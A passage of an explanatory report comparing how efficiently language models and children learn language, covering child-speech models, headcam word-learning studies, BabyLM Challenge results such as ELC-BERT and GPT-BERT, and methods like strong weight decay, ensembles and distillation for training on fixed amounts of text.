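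- They set the number of training updates per hour of speech so that the model would have made about 100,000 updates by the age at which the child understood 50 words.
- They timed the decoder's faster learning to begin around the age at which the child knew half the list.
- They tried four amounts of replay and kept the one that fitted the child best.

Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, reports that models with identical settings learned at almost the same pace, although the children had not. Differences between the children's recordings therefore explain little of why some children learned words earlier than others. The study is stronger evidence that a child's input contains enough information to find sounds and words than that the model learns as a child does.

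#### Replay

Antipov says that without replay, the first version of the model had not learned a single word by the point corresponding to Coral's second birthday. Raviv and colleagues found that models still performed poorly with up to five exposures a day, and that the benefit of more exposures levelled off at about 25 to 30. With 25 exposures, the model is trained on the day's speech once and then on an equal amount of earlier speech 24 times.

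The researchers compare this to the brain's own replay during sleep. Replay may have helped for a simpler reason, however, which is that it gives the model more training. Their own equation for the number of updates is:

updates = hours of speech × exposures × updates per hour

If the other settings stay the same, a model with one exposure makes only a twenty-fifth as many updates as a model with 25. Neural networks learn in small steps, so a model with so few updates would probably do badly whatever the order of its training data. Raviv and colleagues also found that models learned half the checklist sooner when they made more updates per hour. A test of whether sleep-like replay has a special benefit would have to compare it with other kinds of repetition at the same number of updates.

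This much replay would also be hard to fit into a night's sleep. From 14 months on, 24 repetitions of eight hours of speech come to 192 hours a night. A toddler who sleeps for 12 hours would have to replay speech at 16 times normal speed all night, leaving no time to replay anything seen or touched. This supports Byrnes's view that the brain needs much less practice than current methods do, although replay did let Coral's model learn from only about 10 million words a year.

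#### Thinner input

Raviv and colleagues also trained Coral's model on only part of each day's speech. The table adds approximate word counts, calculated from eight hours at about 3,500 words an hour, the median rate for the eight homes.

| Share of each day's speech | Words a day after 14 months | Result at 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28,000 | Nearly all of the 649 checklist words |
| 70% | 20,000 | About 90% as many checklist words as with all the speech |
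| 50% | 14,000 | About 19% as many words of any kind as with all the speech |
| 30% | 8,000 | 80 checklist words |
| 10% | 3,000 | No checklist words |

The researchers conclude that such studies need nearly continuous recordings. But the results also suggest that the model needs more speech than many children get, including those in quiet homes, who still learn to talk. The 329 families in the LENA study averaged 12,700 adult words a day, slightly less than the model had when its vocabulary fell by four-fifths. Frank's lower bound for children is about 3,300 words a day, close to the amount from which the model learned no checklist words.

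This comparison probably makes the model look somewhat worse than it is. LENA counts only clear adult speech, and by the equation above, less speech also means fewer updates. Extra replay might have made up for some of the missing speech. A run with half the speech and twice the replay would show how much, and it would take little compute, since training one model took 42 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

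In another respect, the model had an easier task than a child. The home recordings were noisy, so the researchers used software to transcribe them and a speech synthesiser to read the transcripts aloud. The synthesiser used eight clear female voices, one of which resembled the mother's and was used for 30% of the speech. This removed background noise and overlapping speech, but also natural intonation, which can help infants. Both programs had been trained on far more speech than any child hears, so the model benefited indirectly from data outside the home.

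The study therefore supports the view that much early learning needs no inborn list of phonemes or words. It is weaker evidence that current methods learn as efficiently as a child does, and it did not test grammar or meaning.

### Linking words to objects

An earlier study, *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether a model could learn what some words refer to. It used 61 hours of video from a camera on the head of one child, Sam, between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1% of Sam's waking hours and includes some 250,000 words of speech, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Learns Words From a Human Baby’s Perspective, Using Headcam Footage*.

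The model received still frames from the video, each with a transcript of what someone was saying at the time. One network turned the frame into a list of numbers and another did the same for the words. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and words belonged together, and less alike when they did not. For each frame, the loss was:

loss = −ln[e^(s/τ) ÷ (sum of e^(s′/τ) over all utterances in the batch)]

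Here s is the similarity between the frame and its own utterance, s′ is the frame's similarity to each utterance in turn, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences in similarity. If adults say "ball" in many different scenes, a ball is often the main thing those scenes have in common, so the model gradually links the word to the object.

The researchers tested the model by giving it a word and four frames and having it choose the frame that matched the word. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, a follow-up by Vong and Lake (2025), describes the model's performance as high on 22 kinds of object and place from Sam's own video and modest on 64 categories of unfamiliar images.

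Brenden Lake, the study's senior researcher, told Scientific American that "Today's models don't need as much input as they're getting". In Science News' *How do babies learn words?*, a researcher in Canberra who was not involved in the study said it shows that infants may not need many specialised inborn mechanisms to begin learning words. The claim about infants has better support, because the network learned the names of common things from a small sample of one child's life with no built-in knowledge of language. But it learned only a few dozen names, so the result is weak evidence about how much text a chatbot needs. The network also could not have learned grammar, because it averaged the words in each utterance and ignored their order.

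Vong and Lake repeated the experiment with all three children in SAYCam, the collection that includes Sam's recordings, because a single child might have been an unusually good source of data. Speech recognition software transcribed about 500 hours of video into 266,000 utterances, about seven times as much data as before. Models trained on each child's data learned to match words with objects. More powerful language networks changed the results only modestly, and the researchers suggest that differences between the children's data mattered more.

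#### One pass through a child's life

These models still had an advantage over children, because they went through the same recordings hundreds of times in random order, so a scene from Sam's second year could come just before one from his first. In *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model called BabyCL on SAYCam in a single pass, in the order of the recordings, with a limited store of earlier material to practise on. With the same number of updates, BabyCL did better than other methods that learn from a continuous stream. It also came much closer than they did to a model with repeated, shuffled training, which still did best. Learning in a child's order therefore handicaps these methods, although storing earlier material removes much of the handicap.

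Another difficulty is that people often talk about things the child cannot see, or that are only one object in a cluttered room. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) gave a model a built-in tendency to look for objects first and then match them to words, a simple version of a prior that infants seem to have by about two months. This change raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points over the model from Vong's 2024 study. If inborn knowledge explains much of children's efficiency at learning words, either that knowledge includes much more than this prior or the model used the prior poorly.

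### Grammar and knowledge from home transcripts

In *Baby Scale*, Feng and colleagues trained ordinary language models on transcripts alone. The transcripts came from BabyView, a newer collection of headcam recordings, and covered 20 English-speaking families with children aged 6 to 36 months. They trained one model on each family's transcripts and others on combinations of families. The table gives results for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters.

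| Training text | Grammar | Similarity of word meanings | Properties of things | World knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One family, average of 20 (142,000 tokens) | 55.2% | 0.05 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| Largest single family (726,000 tokens) | 58.1% | 0.04 | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| All 20 families (2.8 million tokens) | 67.1% | 0.15 | 50.5% | 50.1% |

Guessing would score 50% on the tests scored as percentages. The grammar test asks which of two sentences is grammatical. The word-meaning test measures how well the model's similarity judgements correlate with people's, where 1 is perfect agreement. The property test checks, for example, whether a model assigns the properties of animals to something with an invented name after reading that it is a kind of animal. Feng and colleagues removed test items containing words that never appeared in the transcripts, so unfamiliar vocabulary does not explain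 the low scores of the model trained on all the families.

Only grammar improved clearly with more text, which fits the order Zhang and colleagues found. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversations at home may contain too little about the wider world, and that books and experiences outside the home may supply the rest.

The models' weaknesses may be due to the small size of these data sets rather than the learning method. The 20 transcripts together contain roughly 2 million words, which an average child hears in about six months. The largest transcript is only about 4% of what an average child hears by age three. A model trained on all the words from one childhood might do much better on grammar. World knowledge is a harder problem, since that score did not rise at all when the text grew twentyfold. Adults also rarely need to say much of what a toddler knows about the world, such as that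 a cup falls when you let go of it.

To test the effect of more text, the researchers used TinyDialogues, a set of conversations between children and adults invented by GPT-4. Between 10 million and 200 million words, scores on all four tests rose by about the same amount each time the text doubled. For most combinations of model and test, this trend differed significantly from the one for real transcripts. The researchers think the invented conversations may be richer and more varied. Those conversations also draw on what GPT-4 learned from its enormous training set, so the results do not show what a model could learn from only as much human-written text as a child's share.

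Even when families' transcripts contained similar amounts of text, the models trained on them differed in score by several points. Models tended to score higher when neighbouring words in the transcripts predicted each other more strongly, grammatical patterns varied more, and the child talked more. However, the researchers compared 175 features across only 25 data sets, so some of these links could be due to chance. The number of words the child says also tends to rise with the total amount of text.

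Feng and colleagues then checked whether the words that were hard for their models were also hard for children. The models' word probabilities were no better than simple word counts at predicting the age at which children start to say each word. The Princeton study needs a similar check. Its models must predict a word correctly 15 times to count as having learned it, so they will tend to learn common words first, and some of their resemblance to children may come from word frequency alone.

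### Is speech to children better training text?

Adults speak to young children in short, repetitive sentences about things nearby. If this makes language easier to learn, training models on similar text could narrow the gap. Feng, Goodman and Frank tested the idea in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (2024) by training models on 29 million words of speech to children and on equal amounts of other text, including Wikipedia, film subtitles and the BabyLM Challenge mixture. Speech to children had no special advantage, and Feng and colleagues later described it as possibly less informative than the BabyLM mixture.

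The 2024 study also tested whether the order of the training data matters. Arranging the conversations by the child's age, so that the model trained on speech to babies first, made little difference. The order of sentences within a conversation did matter, presumably because each sentence helps to predict the next. Children may still benefit when adults gradually make their speech more complex.

Other comparisons have had similar results. *Child-Directed Language Does Not Consistently Boost Syntax Learning in Language Models* (2025) compared models trained on child-directed speech with models trained on an equal amount of Wikipedia text, in English, French and German. The simplicity and repetition of the speech gave models no reliable advantage in grammar.

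*Learning from Child-Directed Speech in Two-Language Scenarios* (2026) mixed child-directed speech with Wikipedia, using 1.25 million tokens of each. On QAMR, a test of answering questions about a text, the English model scored 52 with the mixture and 39 with child-directed speech alone. The mixture did not consistently beat Wikipedia alone. The general pattern was the same whether the speech came first, Wikipedia came first or the two were in random order. This comparison favours Wikipedia somewhat, because the test uses written sentences, which are more like an encyclopedia than like speech to children.

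Feng, Goodman and Frank concluded that children probably have a more efficient way of learning, not better data. Their experiment is evidence against the words themselves explaining the gap, but it cannot distinguish a better learning method from inborn knowledge. It also left out the setting in which children hear the words. A parent who says "Look, a dog!" is usually pointing at one, and will often correct a child who calls it a cat. A model trained on a transcript gets only the words, with no dog to look at and no chance to make the mistake and be corrected.

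## What the BabyLM competitions found

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, lets researchers train models on up to 100 million words, far more than the BabyView transcripts contain, and change almost anything about how the models learn. Its results are some of the best evidence of how close known methods can come to human ability with a child-sized amount of text.

### The word limit and the tests

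The competition has two main tracks: Strict, which lets entrants use up to 100 million words, and Strict-Small, which lets them use up to 10 million. Warstadt and colleagues, who ran the first edition, started from an estimate that children hear 2 million to 7 million words a year. That comes to between 24 million and 84 million by age 12, which they rounded up to 100 million. They equate the smaller limit with what a child hears in the first two to five years of life.

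The organisers supply a body of text for each track. The table gives the contents of the larger one, in millions of words.

| Source | 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with children (CHILDES) | 4 | 29 |
| Conversations between adults | 9 | 9 |
| Film subtitles | 31 | 20 |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10 | none |
| Children's books and stories | 9 | 26 |
| Other books | 9 | none |
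| Simple English Wikipedia | 15 | 15 |
| Full English Wikipedia | 10 | none |

Since 2024, entrants have been allowed to use their own text instead, as long as it stays within the limit. For 2026, the organisers removed toxic passages from the supplied text because models trained on the earlier version sometimes produced hate speech.

The main grammar test is BLiMP, which consists of paired sentences like these:

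- The cats annoy Tim.
- The cats annoys Tim.

A model gets the pair right if it gives the first sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. A supplement covers questions and dialogue. For example, a reply to "Can I ...?" should normally begin with "You", not "I". A selection of tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE measures language understanding, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing. The organisers added EWoK in 2024 to test basic knowledge of the physical and social world. BabyLM ranks entries on tests like these, whereas contests such as Slowrun rank entries by loss.

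The rule on repetition has changed most. In the first two editions, entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked. Since 2025, a model may process at most 1 billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, usually ten passes through the text. The organisers wanted to make training more like childhood and to reduce the advantage of teams with more computers.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* notes that the rules still do not limit compute, so a team can use as much as it likes on each word. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) defend this choice partly on the grounds that, by some estimates, entries are unlikely to use more compute than a child's brain.

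### A small model against Llama 2

Thirty-one teams submitted 162 models in 2023. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both main tracks. It is a descendant of Google's BERT and, like RoBERTa, learns by filling in hidden words. Its main change to the transformer is that each layer receives a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs, with the weights learned in training.

Warstadt and colleagues gave the same tests to two models trained on far more text, RoBERTa and the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. Entrants tried to beat simple baseline models, the best of which was a 125-million-parameter version of Meta's OPT.

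| Model | Training text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | Language understanding | MSGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 2 trillion tokens | 84% | 75% | 84% | 0.26 |
| RoBERTa | About 30 billion words | 87% | 76% | 79% | 0.24 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85% | 77% | 78% | 0.47 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80% | 67% | 74% | 0.29 |
| Best baseline | 100 million words | 75% | 68% | 70% | 0.13 |

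A BabyLM model beat Llama 2 on BLiMP, its supplement and MSGS, but Llama 2 won by 6 points on language understanding, even though it only had examples in its prompt while the small models received extra training on each task. "Findings of the BabyLM Challenge" states that ELC-BERT beat RoBERTa on every test except language understanding, but its table shows RoBERTa 2 points ahead on BLiMP.

ELC-BERT's one-point lead over Llama 2 on BLiMP means little, because the organisers had to score the two models differently. Llama 2 predicts each word from the words before it, while ELC-BERT uses the words on both sides. The best entry also scored only about 3 points below people. Since Llama 2 was trained on trillions of tokens and did no better than a model trained on 100 million words, BLiMP is too easy to measure the rest of the gap.

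MSGS tests whether a model learns a grammatical rule or a superficial one when both fit its training data. Researchers first train the model to sort sentences into two groups. If "The big dog barked" belongs to one group and "A dog barked" to the other, the model could learn to look for an adjective (the grammatical rule) or for the word "the" (the superficial one). The researchers then test it on "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked", where the two rules give different answers. A score of 1 means the model always follows the grammatical rule, and −1 means it always follows the superficial one.

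Earlier research had found that models like RoBERTa needed more than a billion words before they favoured grammatical rules overall, but ELC-BERT did so with 10 million. At least on this test, a better method can evidently make up for having much less text.

However, ELC-BERT's developers trained it for more than 450 passes over the larger body of text, or about 44 billion words in all. A child who heard 12,700 words a day would need over 9,000 years to hear that many. The developers used more than 2,000 passes for the smaller body of text.

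### Ordering the text from easy to hard

Many entrants have tried curriculum learning, which means giving a model easier material first, much as adults do with small children. Thirteen of the 31 teams did this in 2023. They sorted sentences by length, word frequency, grammatical complexity or how hard they were to predict, and some gradually enlarged the model's vocabulary. Most attempts did not consistently improve results. One team, CLIMB, tested many strategies against careful controls, found no general benefit, and won an award for its negative result.

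Curriculum learning was again the most common approach in 2024. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it was associated with an average score 3.6 points lower, though this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

Later results on curricula are more mixed. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a curriculum raised the entry's score on the BLiMP supplement by 8.5 points but slightly lowered its BLiMP score. In 2025, some teams chose training examples based on the model's current state, picking those that would change its predictions most or that it was most uncertain about. According to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, this worked much better than an order designed by people. The benefit seemed to come from grouping similar examples rather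 than from moving from easy to hard.

These results make it less likely that children learn efficiently just because they hear simple language first. They fit the earlier finding that sorting conversations by the child's age made little difference. They are weaker evidence about what parents do, since a parent adjusts to what a particular child understands, while most entrants fixed the order of the training text in advance. The success of examples chosen for the model somewhat supports the psychologists' argument that children learn quickly partly because they seek out what they need.

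### GPT-BERT and the role of compute

GPT-BERT, also by Charpentier and Samuel, won both tracks in 2024. Its BLiMP score in the Strict track was 2.5 points below the human score.

| Model | Words of text | BLiMP | BLiMP supplement | Language understanding | EWoK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86.1% | 76.8% | 81.5% | 58.4% |
| Best baseline | 100 million | 69.2% | 66.5% | 68.4% | 51.9% |
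| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81.2% | 69.4% | 76.5% | 54.6% |
| Best baseline | 10 million | 69.8% | 59.5% | 63.3% | 50.7% |

#### How GPT-BERT works

GPT-BERT trains one network both to predict the next word, as GPT models do, and to fill in hidden words, as BERT does.

1. The developers make two copies of the training text, one for each task. For each batch of training, the program picks a copy at random.
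2. In a next-word batch, the network can use only earlier words. When it reaches "dog", it has seen "The dog" and has to predict "chased".
3. In a hidden-word batch, the program blanks out some words and lets the network look in both directions. If "chased" is hidden, the network sees "The dog ___ a cat".
4. An ordinary BERT would give its answer at the blank. GPT-BERT gives it one place earlier, at "dog", which is where it also gives its answer in the next-word task.
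5. The program compares the answer with the real word and adjusts the same parameters in both cases.

Step 4 is the main idea. The output at each position is always a guess about the following word, so the two tasks can share every part of the network. If p is the share of next-word batches, the average loss in training is:

loss = p × (next-word loss) + (1 − p) × (hidden-word loss)

Charpentier and Samuel found that one next-word batch for every seven hidden-word batches worked well across the tests, which makes p equal to 1/8.

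The two tasks probably complement each other. Next-word prediction gives the network practice on every word, but each new pass over the text repeats the same predictions. The hidden-word task gives practice on only some words, but different words are hidden on each pass, so repetition stays useful for longer. A 2023 entry called Contextualizer also benefited from varied repetition. Joining pieces of text in 40 different combinations worked better than 40 ordinary passes. A second 2024 entry, AntLM, alternated between the two tasks from one pass to the next and also beat the baselines, so the advantage of combining them is not limited to one team's method.

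GPT-BERT also has a better network than a plain transformer. It keeps ELC-BERT's weighted mixture of layers and adds gates that can turn down the output of individual attention heads, the parts that gather information from other words. It also handles a word's meaning and position separately. The organisers trained a version with about 120 million parameters as a baseline for 2025. It trains on passages of 128 tokens for the first 60% of training, then 256 and finally 512. The share of words hidden during training falls gradually from 30% to 15%.

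#### What else raised scores in 2024

Hu and colleagues found that models trained with more compute tended to score higher. The average score rose by 2.7 points for each unit increase in the logarithm of compute. The best entries may therefore have succeeded partly because they used larger models and made more passes over the training data. In a separate analysis of methods, new training tasks were associated with an average gain of 4.5 points, newly built data sets with 4.8 and new architectures with 3.5.

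Building assumptions about language into models was associated with a loss of 7.3 points. This counts against the idea that adding human-like knowledge of language will close the gap, but few teams tried it, and they may have picked the wrong assumptions. The result is little evidence either way on whether children are born with useful assumptions.

A separate track let entrants add pictures to 100 million words of text. Three teams took part, and none of their eight models beat the organisers' baselines. On the text tests, the best of these models averaged 61.3 and the best baseline 65.2, while GPT-BERT, which was trained on text alone, averaged 75.7. In 2025 the track had one entry, which also failed to beat the baselines.

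The results show that adding images to current methods does not automatically make text easier to learn, but they are weak evidence against the idea that children learn language quickly because they can see the world. The organisers used captioned photographs, which are unlike a child's view of a room in which people talk and things happen. A model can also learn to rely on only the pictures or only the words.

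### Results under the ten-pass limit

In 2025, the organisers introduced the limit on repeated passes and added an interaction track, in which a larger teacher model could give the entrant's model feedback or write text for it. They also began giving separate awards for human-likeness. One part of the human-likeness score measures whether people spend longer reading words to which the model assigns a low probability. Another measures whether the model learns words in roughly the same order as children.

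| Track and award | Winner | Score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, language tests | Simple-Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| Strict, human-likeness | CLASS-IT | 20.4 | 26.5 |
| Strict-Small, language tests | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Strict-Small, human-likeness | MoEP | 31.5 | 19.8 |
| Interaction, language tests | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Interaction, human-likeness | BLM | 20.8 | 20.4 |

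The scores for language tests are lower than in 2024 because the organisers added new tests, so the two years are not directly comparable.

The winners used different methods. Simple-Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to restore text when varying amounts of it are hidden. AMLM-Hard-Decay hides words more often when the model predicts them poorly. MoEP is a mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. CLASS-IT received extra training in following instructions. BLM was trained with reinforcement learning to write stories that a Llama model graded highly for readability, coherence and creativity.

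No winner in Strict beat the best GPT-BERT baseline, and AMLM-Hard-Decay's advantage in Strict-Small was only one point, so the competition made little visible progress on language tests that year. It did help to separate better learning from heavier use of compute. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship between compute and scores in Strict or Strict-Small once the limit applied. The organisers also trained GPT-BERT and a standard GPT-2 of about the same size for ten passes over the same text. The best version of GPT-BERT scored 63.0 on the language tests and GPT-2 scored 55.4, so GPT-BERT's advantage did not depend on hundreds of passes.

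The interaction results are harder to interpret. BLM used fewer than a million tokens of interaction, and it improved most at telling a coherent story and keeping track of where things were. But its teacher had learned from trillions of tokens, and only the words the teacher passes on count toward the limit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the teacher's data rather than from feedback, although children also learn from parents who know more than they do. Choshen and colleagues report that no interaction entry did better than the models in the Strict track, and they have since merged the interaction and picture tracks into the main ones.

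### Beyond English

The 2026 edition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants can mix the three in any proportion, up to the equivalent of 100 million words. The organisers adjust the count because the same content takes different amounts of text in different languages. For example, 105 megabytes of Dutch count as equal to 100 megabytes of English. The text comes from *BabyBabelLM* (2026), a collection in 45 languages, intended to provide as much content in each as 100 million English words.

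*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper by entrants, reports that the best leaderboard scores on 6 May, before the October workshop, were 80.75% on English BLiMP, 81.70% on a Dutch equivalent and 78.60% on a Chinese one. The Dutch and Chinese scores came from models trained on only about 50 million words of the language being tested. Because the three tests contain different sentences, comparing the scores cannot establish which language is easier to learn. The scores do suggest that models can learn grammar from little text in languages other than English.

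*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026), another entry, describes a version of GPT-BERT with only 12 million parameters that runs the text through the same layers several times. Trained on 10 million words, the model scored 71.2% on BLiMP, compared with 65.2% for a GPT-2 baseline ten times its size. GPT-2 still had a slightly higher overall score.

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese that drew 18 teams. The overall winner, BabyDragon-v4, used pretraining adapted to the Chinese writing system.

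### Grammar outside the paired sentences

Warstadt and colleagues argue that high BLiMP scores reflect real knowledge of grammar, because linguists use the same kind of paired sentences to study people. Models from the 2024 competition had also learned various less common constructions, including some that look identical to constructions with a different structure.

Results on other tests are weaker. In "What did the dog chase?", "what" stands for something missing after "chase". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place the gap. "The cat that the dog chased" contains the same kind of link, so someone who has learned the general rule can use it in both. Research presented in 2025 at EMNLP, a major language-technology conference, found that models trained on BabyLM text learn these links only partly and often fail to apply what they learn from one construction to another. Such a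 model can get many BLiMP pairs right by learning each construction separately.

At the 2025 workshop, Askari and colleagues also compared models with children on whether they notice when a speaker breaks the usual rules of conversation, such as being truthful and giving as much information as the listener needs. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million, but still well below children. The models had most trouble judging whether a reply was informative enough. These skills depend on what speakers know and want, which is rarely spelled out in a transcript.

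Another team found that children consistently used the article "a" before "the", while models learned "the" first, probably because it is so common. A model that ends up with the same grammar as a child may therefore have learned it differently.

### World knowledge and learning from examples

Scores on EWoK, a test of world knowledge, have hardly improved. In 2024, most entries scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing, and the best scored 58.4%. Many teams had at first reported 60% to 70%, probably because of a scoring error. When a model gave two answers the same probability, the software always picked the first one. After the organisers made it choose at random, most scores fell to between 50% and 60%. The highest score on the 2026 Strict leaderboard was 59.5% at the time of *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*.

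Hu and colleagues suggest that the competition's text may not contain the knowledge that EWoK tests, or that current models may learn the patterns of language more easily than facts about the world. Both could be true. The models trained on home transcripts had the same weakness. A child can learn much of what EWoK tests by handling things and watching people, so these results fit the view that a word count leaves out an important part of a child's experience, although adding photographs has not yet helped the models.

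BabyLM models also cannot learn a task from a few examples in a prompt. The organisers tested their language understanding this way in several editions, but the scores were often no better than chance, so for some tasks they train each model further on thousands of labelled examples. Charpentier and colleagues cite research showing that the parts of a network needed for in-context learning form only after it has processed 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens. Ten passes over 100 million words come to about 1.3 billion tokens. Frank's judgement that models trained on human-sized data lack this ability still holds for these entries, and the ability matters more for the data-efficiency gap than a few points on BLiMP.

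### How much text the better methods save

The competition's scores allow a rough estimate of the data-efficiency multiple. In 2024, GPT-BERT did better on all four tests with 10 million words than the best baseline did with 100 million. That suggests a multiple of at least ten, but the organisers had trouble training that baseline properly, and GPT-BERT's developers could train it on the same data as many times as they liked.

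The 2025 results give a fairer comparison because both models made ten passes over their training text. GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words, scored up to 57.3 on the language tests, while GPT-2, trained on 100 million, scored 55.4. GPT-BERT was again more than ten times as data-efficient, and this time it also processed only a tenth as many words in total. However, the organisers deliberately kept GPT-2's training simple, so a well-tuned version might have needed less text to reach the same score.

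These findings favour the view that better methods can close most of the gap in grammar. Researchers have come within a few points of human scores on BLiMP using very small models with no built-in grammar and no more words than a child hears. The gap in knowledge and reasoning is four to five orders of magnitude, so a tenfold reduction in training data is small by comparison, and the competition has not produced comparable progress in those areas. We can't tell from those results whether the models fall short because they lack the right learning method or because they lack experience, since BabyLM models lack both.

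Even ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words, which an average child would take more than 200 years to hear. Children still learn much more from each word than GPT-BERT does, unless replay in the brain has the same effect as extra passes.

It is also unclear how much these methods would help the developers of leading models. GPT-BERT is designed for cases where text is scarce and the model has to train on it repeatedly. A developer with trillions of tokens may train on most of them only once, so a training task that makes repetition more useful would help less until new text runs short.

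## How much more can be learned from a fixed amount of text

GPT-BERT's results raise the question of how far developers with plenty of compute but no more text can make up for the shortage by training further on the text they have. In small experiments, researchers have reached a loss that simpler training needs about 4 to 16 times as much text to match. Much of that range comes from the choice of baseline.

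### Repeating the text

The simplest use of extra compute is to train on the same text again. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026), Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that up to four passes over a body of text were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, but that further passes soon became much less useful.

Training a model on the same text too many times makes it worse. Kim and colleagues trained models of an ordinary design, with the usual settings, on only 200 million tokens of web text, or about 150 million words, and looked for the best number of passes for each model size. Beyond that number, loss on unseen text began to rise because of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training text at the expense of patterns that hold elsewhere. Making the model ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1,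 and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss from this standard setup was 3.75.

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a formula in which loss keeps falling with every pass over the data. They knew some of their runs had overfitted and left most of those out of the fit.

### Stronger weight decay

Weight decay is a standard defence against overfitting. At each update, the training program shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero:

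new value = old value × (1 − learning rate × weight decay) − the usual adjustment

The learning rate sets the size of each update. A parameter stays large only if updates from the training text keep increasing it, so a pattern that occurs in a single passage is less likely to have a lasting effect.

Developers commonly set weight decay to 0.1, often by copying earlier recipes. Kim and colleagues searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of passes through the text for each model. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest models, about 30 times the usual value. The best number of passes was 16 for the smaller models and 8 for the larger ones.

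With these settings, larger models did better again. The results fit this formula, where N is the number of parameters in billions:

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

As models get larger, their loss would therefore approach 3.43. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was already within about 0.04 of that limit, so larger models would reduce the loss only slightly.

### Averaging several models

Kim and colleagues got more from an ensemble, which involves training several models separately and averaging their scores for each possible next token. The models start from different random numbers and train on the same text in different orders. The table gives the lowest loss that each method reached or would approach with unlimited compute.

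| Training on 200 million tokens | Loss |
|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best size and number of passes | 3.75 |
| One ever-larger model with strong weight decay | 3.43 |
| Ever more models of 300 million parameters, with the best settings for a single model | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Ever more models, each ever larger | 3.17 |

An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each beat the limit for a single model of any size. One theory is that text often contains several clues to the same answer, and a single model tends to rely on one of them, while separately trained models rely on different ones. Consistent with this theory, a large ensemble works best when each member makes about twice as many passes over the text with half the weight decay, and so overfits more than would be ideal for a model used alone.

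### Reading a multiple off two loss curves

To turn a lower loss into a data-efficiency multiple, researchers take these steps:

1. Train the baseline on several amounts of text and draw a curve of its loss against the amount.
2. Train the better method on an amount D and note its loss.
3. Find the larger amount, D′, at which the baseline's curve reaches the same loss.
4. Divide D′ by D.

Kim and colleagues trained the baseline on 200 million, 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and drew a curve of the form L = E + A/D^α through the results. Step 3 then has an exact solution:

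D′/D = [(baseline's loss at D − E) ÷ (better method's loss at D − E)]^(1/α)

They fitted such curves to three recipes and got values of α between 0.23 and 0.24 and values of E between 1.89 and 1.96. With the midpoints of those ranges, the losses of 3.75 and 3.17 give:

(3.75 − 1.925) ÷ (3.17 − 1.925) ≈ 1.47

1.47^(1/0.235) ≈ 5.1

This is close to the published multiple of 5.17. Loss falls so slowly as the amount of text grows that a 15% drop in loss is equivalent to having about five times as much text. For the same reason, small errors in loss noticeably change the multiple. When the researchers repeated their runs with different random seeds, the estimated limit for a single model moved by up to 0.02. A change of that size in the figure of 3.17 would move the multiple by 0.3 to 0.4.

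The figure of 5.17 is also for an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five members with 1.4 billion parameters each, and its multiple was 3.75 (the baseline's loss was also 3.75, by coincidence). The best single model had a multiple of 2.09. These two multiples are safer figures, and they are more impressive than they may look because the baseline was already allowed as many passes over the text as were useful.

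### Putting the ensemble back into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation can remove most of this compute. Kim and colleagues used an ensemble to generate new text, then trained a fresh model on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The ensemble of eight had a loss of 3.32, and the best 300-million-parameter model trained without distillation had a loss of 3.57. The distilled model, also with 300 million parameters, reached 3.36, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

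More surprisingly, a new model trained partly on text generated by a single 300-million-parameter model of the same size did better than the model that generated it. The new model's loss was about 3.43, which is the limit a single model would approach as its size increased. The generated text contains no facts that were missing from the original text, so the improvement must come from making better use of the original. One explanation is that the new model combines its own way of fitting the text with the first model's, as an ensemble would. In some other studies, training on a model's output made the next model worse. Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture.

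### The mathematics result

Loss is only a proxy for ability, so Kim and colleagues also tested their models on benchmarks. Their best ensemble outperformed the best standard model by 9% on average across three sets of basic science and common-sense questions. They then trained Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 further on mathematical text.

| Further training | Average score on three mathematics tests |
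|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, original settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
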